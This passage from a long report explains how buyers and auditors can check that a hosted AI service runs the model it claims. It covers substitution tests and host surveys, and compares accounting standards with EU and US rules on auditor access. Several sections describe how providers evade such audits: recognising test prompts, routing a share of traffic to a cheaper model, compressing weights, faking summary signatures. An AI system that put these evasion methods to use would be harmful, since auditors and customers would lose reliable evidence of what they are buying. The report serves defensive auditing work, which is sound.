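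Knowing that deception is possible does not help auditors much. American law had long banned devices that disable pollution controls, and Volkswagen had paid a $120,000 fine over them in 1974, but its later cars used them and still passed official tests for years.

The lack of cases also has innocent explanations. Formal safety audits of AI models are recent and few, so providers have had little opportunity to cheat in one. A provider that cheated would need every employee who knew to stay silent, and if caught, it could lose customers who rely on its word. Meta's staff wrote down what they were doing, and Reuters had the documents within about a year. But Volkswagen's engineers began work on their software in 2006, and the public didn't find out for nine years.

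## Measurements: whether a hosted service runs the model it names

A host that swaps one model for another leaves traces in its responses, so researchers can test for substitution without waiting for a leak. They send the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted reference copy of the named model, then compare the responses. Since even a genuine model's responses vary, they have to determine whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the same model would.

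Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how alike two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same character. The distance between the service and the reference is

D = S_ref + S_serv − 2 · S_mix

where S_ref is the average similarity of two reference responses, S_serv that of two service responses, and S_mix that of one response from each. If the averages are 12, 14 and 11 matching positions, D is 12 + 14 − 22 = 4. If both sets came from one model, the three averages would be nearly equal and D would be close to zero.

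To judge whether a distance of 4 is large, the auditor pools the responses, splits them at random into two new sets and computes D again, repeating this many times. If only 5 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is about 0.5%, meaning that a genuine service would produce a distance this large in about one of every 200 audits.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Each audit used 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about 10 responses per prompt. The test typically detected compressed weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time. It was much less likely to detect a model whose only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When a model had been fine-tuned with one pass over 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even if the examples were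 code and the test used Wikipedia text.

### The first survey of hosts

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular host) at nine companies. Each was advertised as one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run genuine copies for comparison. They failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the genuine model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

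Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity. At a 1% significance level, less than one failure would be expected by chance if all 31 were honest. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed changes that could affect responses. Fireworks reused stored responses to similar questions, and Together compressed some weights. All of Together's endpoints passed, so either they used uncompressed weights or the test missed the compression. Liang co-founded Together, but says the company did not see the results before publication.

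A failed test shows that the responses differ from the reference, but not why. Perplexity's responses were less varied than the reference, and three sample continuations of one passage all named the same publisher and year. Different sampling settings could cause this even if the model were the same. Still, the difference was large, about the same as that between the genuine Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

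### Naming the model behind a service

Later surveys tried to identify which model was responding. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Models often agree on these, but each has some unusual answers that it keeps repeating. Parikh collected answers from 94 models and scored each one as a candidate for the unknown service:

score = Σ log( (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 · V) )

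For each answer the service gives, n is how many times the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many times Parikh had asked the candidate that question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. Suppose N is 8 and V is 20. An answer contributes log 0.61 for a candidate that gave it six times and log 0.01 for one that never gave it, so that single answer makes the first candidate 61 times as likely as the second. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

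In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The survey cost $7.20. It found that 92 endpoints matched the model they named, but one sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. That endpoint called itself Gemma in two of three replies. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, exactly matching Gemma's counts, while genuine Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the survey, four of ten requests for Maverick that did not specify a host went to this endpoint.

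The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts and within days had stopped listing the endpoint. Of the other three mismatches, one looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which was Mistral's own service for a Mistral model.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with others offering the same model, much as an equality test does. This comparison flagged 22 endpoints, but 18 of them matched the model they named. Gao's 11 failures therefore don't show that 11 models were swapped.

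The results are worse for unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to proprietary models in countries where the developers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers caution that such a match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it or show intent.

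Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Gateways sell access to several developers' models through one account. The researchers trained classifiers on responses from the developers' own services. The classifiers recognised 97% of OpenAI's GPT-5 responses as GPT-5, but only 13% of the responses from one gateway.

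| Survey | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for Llama models at nine hosts | 11 gave different responses from the published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 looked like another model |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten commercial gateways | Share of "GPT-5" responses recognised as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97% |
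| Parikh | 96 endpoints for open models on OpenRouter | 4 did not match, one of them clearly another developer's model |

These figures suggest that the bank should worry more about an anonymous reseller than about an established host of open models. They do not show a trend, because the surveys tested different sellers with different methods. None of the surveys measured how often a developer substitutes models on its own service.

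### Compressed weights and mixed traffic

Some substitutes are hard to detect from text alone. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that most services do not reveal even the probabilities of the words they choose. In earlier research that they review, providers could evade detection by compressing the weights, sending a random share of requests to a second model, or treating known benchmark questions differently. Benchmark scores are also a poor check. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, it scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, against 44.6% for the real model. The only clear gap was on a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

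A host is harder to catch when it sends only some requests to a substitute model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks services for random digits and sequences, which models produce with characteristic biases. The number of requests an auditor needs follows the formula for any rare behaviour, where p is the share of traffic sent to the substitute multiplied by the chance that one of its responses reveals the substitution. If that chance is 20% and the host substitutes every response, 15 requests are enough for a 95% chance of detection. If the host substitutes one response in ten, the auditor needs 150.

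The same paper reports more promising results for detecting compression, finding that random sequences can expose 4-bit weights, and more easily in larger models. The equality test is less reliable when the substitute is a close relative of the named model. In tests on honest and dishonest services that Zhang and colleagues built, it missed 18.7% of substitutions, while the fingerprinting method LLMmap missed 5%.

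Zhu and colleagues also try to make the test harder for a provider to recognise, using prompts that can look like ordinary requests. This makes it harder for the provider to answer the test with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. For each prompt, the auditor generates many responses from a genuine copy, scores them, and checks where the service's response ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks suggest a substitute.

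### Honest changes that look like substitution

All these tests compare a service with a reference in one configuration. But a provider may have good reasons to change the system prompt, the sampling settings or the amount of reasoning while keeping the same model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in services for coding agents, which write and run code for a developer. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice permits. With reasoning switched off, three existing tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, rejected the honest service in every audit. Lu and colleagues' own measurements, when compared only with the default configuration, led to false accusations in 68.6% of audits of honest services.

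For the open models, collecting more data raised the rate at which one group of measurements wrongly flagged honest services, from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. The test assumes that the service uses the default configuration, so with enough data it detects any departure from it, including those an honest service makes.

Allowing for larger differences does not solve this either, because switching off reasoning can change an agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a 4-bit copy or a version with its refusals removed. When Lu and colleagues widened the tolerance until every honest configuration passed, the test caught only 26.3% of substitutes.

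Their remedy is to list the permitted configurations in a "deployment contract" and treat the list as part of the provider's claim. The auditor runs the genuine model in every configuration g on the list, compares the service with each, and obtains a p-value p_g for each comparison. It rejects the claim only if

max p_g ≤ 0.05

Suppose the contract allows three configurations and the p-values are 0.001, 0.30 and 0.002. The service passes because its behaviour is consistent with the second configuration. A single configuration must account for all the evidence, so a substitute cannot pass by matching the genuine model's coding habits in one configuration and its answers to test questions in another.

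This reduced false accusations on Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, CertClaim never exceeded its permitted error rate by a statistically clear margin. Its average AUROC was 0.992, while no existing method averaged more than 0.77. CertClaim was weakest against models that blended the claimed weights with those of a close relative, where its AUROC was 0.877.

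A provider that recognises the test can still make a substituted model harder to detect. When Lu and colleagues let the genuine model answer half of one set of test questions, detection of the 4-bit copy fell to 15%. A simple text classifier, given ten leaked audits made up of invented coding tasks, recognised at least 99.6% of later ones. It recognised at most 1.1% when the auditor used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests.

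Each extra configuration in the contract gives a substitute another chance to pass, so a provider has reason to ask for a long list. The bank should agree only to configurations it is willing to receive, and an auditor should test the assistant's safety in each of them.

### Reasoning summaries as evidence

Another approach adds a secret signature to the model's text. Many services hide a model's full reasoning but show a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use these summaries as the only evidence in an audit. Before deployment, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a summary and computes

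Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If a genuine summary contains 60 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 6, a summary with only 40 has a Z of about −3.3. That is strong evidence that the named model did not write it.

The signature does not appear in the response, so it should not make the bank's assistant less useful. But the provider must cooperate by giving the auditor access to the models and then running the add-on. The test also covers only the summary, so a provider could pass by using the genuine model for the summary and a cheaper one for the response. Heavy rewriting can weaken the signature, and a provider may learn to imitate it from enough examples.

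### Finding a reference to trust

An equality test is only as reliable as its reference. For an open model, the auditor can download the published weights and run them. For a closed model, the usual reference is the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) used official services as the reference for most of its 16 models and its own copies for two families with published weights. Using the developer's service as the reference works for auditing a reseller but not for auditing the developer, because the auditor would be comparing the service with itself.

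Marketplaces also complicate testing because one model name can cover several hosts. Parikh estimated that 17% of the reference answers for Mistral Small 3.2 came from the endpoint that later failed to match. The conclusions held when Parikh replaced the mixed references with answers from known hosts. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by what they know and get wrong, avoids the problem by fixing the host and turning off automatic rerouting.

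An auditor of a closed model can at least save the model's responses on the day of the audit. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's current responses with its earlier ones to see whether it has changed. If the audit firm gives the saved responses to the bank, the bank can test whether its assistant still behaves like the audited service. The bank still would not know which weights either one used, or whether the provider recognised the auditor. Proof of the weights has to come from the provider's machines, for example through a hardware-signed report.

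### The right name on an unsafe service

Even perfect proof of identity would not show the bank whether the model is safe. A model can have a planted trigger and still be the model the provider names, and Camargo describes how a host could make the right model favour a sponsor's product without labelling this as advertising. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers of a hosted open model are buying a particular host's changing service.

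Zhang and colleagues' fingerprinting method identified the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the resellers' versions answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for the model on Google's own service. They also gave less harmful responses to some disguised dangerous requests, so a safety test through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was. The cause is unknown. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have changed settings that affect performance.

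### How long a finding lasts

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a fairness finding still holds after the audit. Facchini gave language models startup pitches that were identical except for the founders' names and universities, and had the models decide whether to invest and how much. The audit ran in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

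By the second audit, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth had kept its name and still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The replacements for the retired models also favoured these founders, by different amounts. In the final audit, the bias appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch.

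The general finding that these models favour elite universities therefore still held a year later, but the figures for each model did not. Facchini calls a change in how a provider serves the same model "version drift", and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift". Only one model could be compared directly under the same name, so the study cannot show how quickly findings usually become outdated. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before such changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less than it had promised.

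### What a buyer can do

The bank can first ask for a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest release. Its contract should list the permitted configurations and require notice of changes. If the bank buys through a marketplace, it should specify a single host and disable rerouting.

The bank should then keep a record with every response. Facchini recommends that providers state the exact model version each time. Some services also return a code called a system fingerprint, and Lin and colleagues treat a change in it during a conversation as a sign of a possible model switch. The provider supplies these labels itself, but the bank can check them against other evidence, such as the number of tokens billed. *AgentProv* (2026) compared billed tokens with the number that the auditor's messages should have used. It found nine OpenRouter endpoints with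 a constant surplus of 1 to 25 tokens, a sign of hidden system prompts. A normal bill does not rule out such additions, since Parikh found five models that could give the date although no tokens had been billed for supplying it.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can show normal uptime and speed while updates, compression or rerouting change the model behind it. To detect such changes, they send the service the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the responses with earlier ones. The bank could run the same test from an ordinary customer account. It could use the kinds of question its own customers ask, because the result can depend on the type of prompt. In Gao's survey, one endpoint passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding and general instructions.

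Frequent tests also produce false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a weekly test has about a 41% chance of wrongly flagging an unchanged service at least once a year. The bank should repeat a failed test with fresh responses before it complains to the provider. If the difference persists, or the provider announces a change, the bank needs to repeat the fairness and privacy tests that its certificate is based on, because an equality test does not measure whether the new behaviour is better or worse.

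## Laws and auditing standards: what access they require

The bank can use its contract to ask for dated versions and notice of changes to the model, but it may be too small a customer to make the provider open its systems to an auditor. A law could require the provider to give that access. Auditors could also insist on access by refusing to sign without enough evidence, as accountants do. The accountants' rules were not written for language models, but they deal with missing evidence more precisely than the AI laws do.

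### When an accountant cannot obtain the evidence

Accountants use the term scope limitation for an auditor's inability to obtain the evidence it needs. The main rule is in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries apply to company accounts. Under ISA 705, the auditor must judge what errors could be undetected because the evidence is missing. If those errors could be material, meaning large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. If they could also be pervasive, it cannot give an opinion at all.

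Errors are pervasive if they extend beyond specific items in the accounts, if they could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they affect disclosures that readers need in order to understand them. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version, has the same definition. The two judgements lead to these results:

| What the auditor concludes | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
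|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| There is not enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for the possible effects of a gap, which it describes. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why.

Some scope limitations are nobody's fault, such as when a company's records no longer exist or the auditor is appointed too late to observe the annual stock count. Management can also impose one, for example by barring the auditor from the stock count or not letting it ask outsiders to confirm account balances. If another procedure yields enough evidence, there is no scope limitation.

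When management restricts the audit in a way that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee the company, usually the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor still can't get it and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise decline to give an opinion. It may have to explain a withdrawal to regulators or the company's owners. It may also reassess the risk of fraud because of the restriction.

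The IAASB also requires an auditor that disclaims an opinion to write that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them. The auditor must normally leave out the usual discussion of the most significant parts of the audit, since such detail could make the accounts look more credible than they are. It also cannot disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and approve one part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules. An AI audit firm that followed these rules could not briefly admit to limited access and then fill its report with reassuring test results.

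ISA 705 applies to financial statements. For other subjects, such as a company's emissions or its security controls, accountants can use ISAE 3000, another of the board's standards. The accountant measures the subject against set criteria and gives either reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, or limited assurance, which requires less work. Brundage and colleagues propose numbered assurance levels for AI audits. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant without sufficient evidence must qualify its conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw. If a client announces restrictions in advance and the accountant expects them to lead to a disclaimer, it must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it to.

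Instead of giving access, a provider might offer a signed letter confirming that the checkpoint the auditor tested is the one on sale. Accountants call such a letter a written representation. Under the auditing standard ISA 580, auditors must obtain written representations but cannot rely on them alone, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence they must collect. If the auditor seriously doubts management's integrity, or management will not sign the required statements, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. The letter about the checkpoint is therefore worth keeping on file because it would make a later denial harder, but it cannot replace access, since a provider that had swapped the model would also have good reason to sign it.

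### What opinion a black-box audit would support

Suppose an accountant audited the bank's assistant under these rules. The accountant sent 400 loan enquiries, half in men's names and half in women's, through an account the provider had set up for the audit. The assistant encouraged men to apply 1 percentage point more often than women, well within the 5-point limit.

The accountant first has to consider whether an undetected error could be material. It could, because altering eight of 400 answers would make a 5-point gap look like a 1-point gap.

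Whether the possible error is pervasive depends on what the certificate covers. If the provider used a different model to answer the auditor, the error would undermine the fairness test, the privacy test and everything else in the report. That seems to meet the definition of pervasive, so the accountant would have to disclaim or withdraw unless it found another source of evidence.

For a hosted service, it might find one. The accountant could run the whole test again from ordinary customer accounts. If it had good grounds to believe that the provider did not recognise them, it would have evidence of what customers receive. This would not help if the bank planned to run the weights itself, because a filter in the provider's serving layer might be responsible for the good answers. Applied to four possible certificates, the rules would probably give these results:

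| What the certificate would claim | Evidence from a black-box audit | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The service gave these 400 answers to the auditor's account in March | The auditor's own records | Clean opinion |
| The service treated customers alike in March | Sufficient only if the test ran through accounts the provider did not recognise | Clean or qualified opinion with such accounts, disclaimer without them |
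| The checkpoint that the bank will run treats customers alike | Nothing connects the answers to that checkpoint | Disclaimer or withdrawal |
| The model contains no hidden trigger | None that would be sufficient | The accountant should decline the work |

An auditor can nearly always reach a clean opinion by narrowing the claim being audited. ISAE 3000 limits this by requiring an engagement to have a rational purpose. A formal opinion stating only that the auditor received a given set of 400 answers would hardly meet that requirement. An agreed-upon procedures report would be more suitable. In it, the accountant describes the tests it ran and what it found, without giving an opinion, so the bank would have to decide for itself how much to rely on the answers.

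Financial auditors sometimes give clean opinions to companies that later turn out to be frauds. The standard of reasonable assurance allows for this, because a careful audit can miss a well-hidden scheme. But before signing, a financial auditor is expected to watch the stock count and may write to the company's bank to confirm the balance. The equivalents for an AI auditor would be to see which weights the servers load and to get confirmation from a source the provider does not control, such as a report signed by the hardware. An auditor with black-box access can do neither and has to rely on what the provider sends.

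ISA 705 also requires auditors to disclaim an opinion in what it describes as extremely rare cases, where they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because the uncertainties could interact. Such cases might be less rare in AI audits. An audit firm could be satisfied with the weights, the filters and the routing rules separately without knowing how the assistant behaves when all three work together.

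### Certificates for a management system

The provider might instead show the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep improving how it develops or uses AI. The organisation goes through a list of controls, including testing its systems, monitoring them in use and keeping logs, and must justify leaving any out.

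A certifier auditing against ISO/IEC 42001 examines the organisation's processes. It can ask whether the provider tests each release and see records of the tests, but it does not have to test a model itself. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for these certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI, but does not change what they certify. The general rules for certifying management systems forbid companies from using the certificate in a way that implies approval of a product.

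The certificate still helps with some of the bank's worries. A provider that records every version and reviews every change is less likely to ship the wrong checkpoint by accident, and a later auditor can examine its records. The certificate offers little protection against a provider that intends to deceive, because the provider can do so outside the documented process.

### European Union: audits of platforms, inspections of models

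The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a broad right of access. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions orally or in writing, and not hamper the audit. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

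Article 37 has its own version of the scope limitation, under which an auditor that could not examine something or reach an opinion must explain why in its report. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Under a later Commission regulation, a positive opinion requires reasonable assurance. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

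With this kind of access, the Japanese regulators who searched Meta's Ad Library could have drawn a random sample of ads from the company's own data. Article 37 also covers the platform as it runs, so an auditor on the premises could compare the system under review with the one in use, although the Article does not expressly require this. Article 37 would help the bank little, because it applies only if the bank's provider runs a platform or search engine of that size, and the audit would cover the provider's duties under the Digital Services Act, not the fairness of its model towards loan customers.

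Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets a public authority, the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the bank's assistant. It can do so to investigate serious risks at European level, or to check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents the Commission has requested are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API (the interface that lets software send questions to a model) or other technical means, including source code. The Article does not mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them.

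Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' own duties began. A provider that denies access, or gives misleading information in response to a formal request for documents, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines give a provider a strong reason not to submit the wrong model. But Article 92 does not explicitly require a check that the model under evaluation is the one customers use, and it would allow an evaluation through an API alone, which is black-box access. The Commission also decides when to evaluate a model, so neither the bank nor its audit firm can demand an evaluation.

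The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The bank's loan classifier would probably count as one. For most high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, which is a first-party audit.

### The Code of Practice and its exemptions

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of the most capable general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety and security chapter, the people who evaluate a model for severe risks need suitable qualifications and enough time, access, information, computing power and technical support.

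Under the Code, access should be appropriate to the evaluation, but the Code does not specify how much access that means in practice. A provider could argue that an API is appropriate for evaluating a particular risk, while the evaluator wants the weights. More access makes an evaluation more reliable but also increases the chance, probably small, that an evaluator leaks something valuable.

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the process, or if they have searched early enough and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

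Both exemptions are sensible, because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste their time. But the provider makes the first judgement about whether each exemption applies. It decides whether its new model is similar to the old one, which an outside auditor might want to check. It also runs the search for evaluators, and strict terms on confidentiality or pay could leave it with no candidates.

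A separate part of the Code, on monitoring after release, is more specific and calls for signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, to the reasoning those versions write, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This is a good way to find dangerous abilities. But a version without safeguards is deliberately different from the one customers receive, so evaluators can learn little from it about the protection in the bank's service.

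### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws mainly address catastrophes. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving such a model. The harm from an assistant that discourages women from applying for loans would fall far below these thresholds.

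The laws also leave out most hosts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. California and Illinois likewise define a frontier developer as one that trains a model. A marketplace seller that substitutes a cheaper model would therefore not violate these laws, although it might be breaching its contract or violating consumer law.

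The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess such risks. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. These provisions don't require the developer to hire an evaluator or give one access, so it could comply by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator was involved.

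California relies on a rule that bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might well break this rule by telling the public that outsiders had tested the model on sale when they had tested a safer one, but the state could enforce the rule only if someone discovered the difference. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

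New York's RAISE Act has no clause giving auditors access, because it does not require third-party audits. Earlier drafts did, but the final version dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers must still publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

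### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply. This audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

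The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking, forbid copies, and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. These limits are reasonable for something as valuable as a model's weights, but an auditor with incomplete notes and no copies of the evidence would find it hard to defend a critical finding later.

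It is unclear whether "materials" in this clause includes model weights, logs and access to the servers, or only documents. The answer depends on what the auditor needs to check compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to write a risk framework, follow it, publish reports and avoid misleading statements. An auditor could check much of this from documents and interviews, without querying the model.

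No clause requires anyone to check that the model the evaluators tested is the model the public uses. An auditor would still have to check this if the developer had promised in its own framework that every released model would match the tested checkpoint, but the developer could avoid the check by leaving that promise out.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers could then see whether the auditor had worked only from documents, unless that passage was redacted.

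The Act does not specify what an auditor should do if the developer withholds something, but it does require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American auditing standards have a rule on scope limitations much like ISA 705, so an accountant could argue that the Act obliges an auditor to qualify its conclusion or decline to give one. An AI testing firm might reply that those standards are for financial accounts. Nobody will have to settle the question until audits begin in 2028.

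The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the Act and $3 million each time after that. For a company just large enough to be covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Failing to have the required audit is a listed violation, but refusing access is not listed separately. To penalize a refusal, the state's attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires.

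The Act may do more against deliberate deception by protecting employees. It bars developers from punishing staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents who tell the authorities, with reasonable cause, that the developer has broken the Act. In the documented cases, insiders' documents revealed what regulators could not see from outside. An engineer who knows about a swapped checkpoint may likewise be the auditor's best source.

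Other state laws deal with who may act as an auditor. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two California laws from 2026. One requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. The other creates a register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors. Registration may keep out unqualified firms, but black-box access limits what a qualified firm can detect just as much.

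### The White House accord

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight it calls for. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

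At a December 3 meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

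The companies could hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor hired that early can comment on the standards while the company is drafting them, but may find it harder to criticise rules it helped to write.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess the companies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. It also applies to access, since none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies what the external auditor may see.

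Desai also describes a new commercial service that addresses one of the bank's problems. It combines SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on a company's controls, with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated tests would limit how long a change could go unnoticed, but a provider that recognised the tester could still prepare for each round.

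### Conditions that evaluators set themselves

Evaluators can also refuse work offered on bad terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, its access and how openly it can report. Governments are working on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) and describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

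No law makes a developer accept such conditions. The conditions work only if enough evaluators insist on them, because otherwise a developer can hire one that does not. Accountants were also tempted to undercut each other, but they can more easily refuse work that doesn't meet their conditions because professional rules bind their competitors too. AI evaluators have no comparable professional body that could discipline a firm for giving a clean opinion on too little evidence.

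Of the laws and standards compared here, only an assurance standard such as ISAE 3000 would in effect require the auditor to check that it was auditing the right model, and only if the certificate made a claim about the model in use.

| Rule | Who gives access | To whom | What access | Must anyone check that the audited model is the deployed one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
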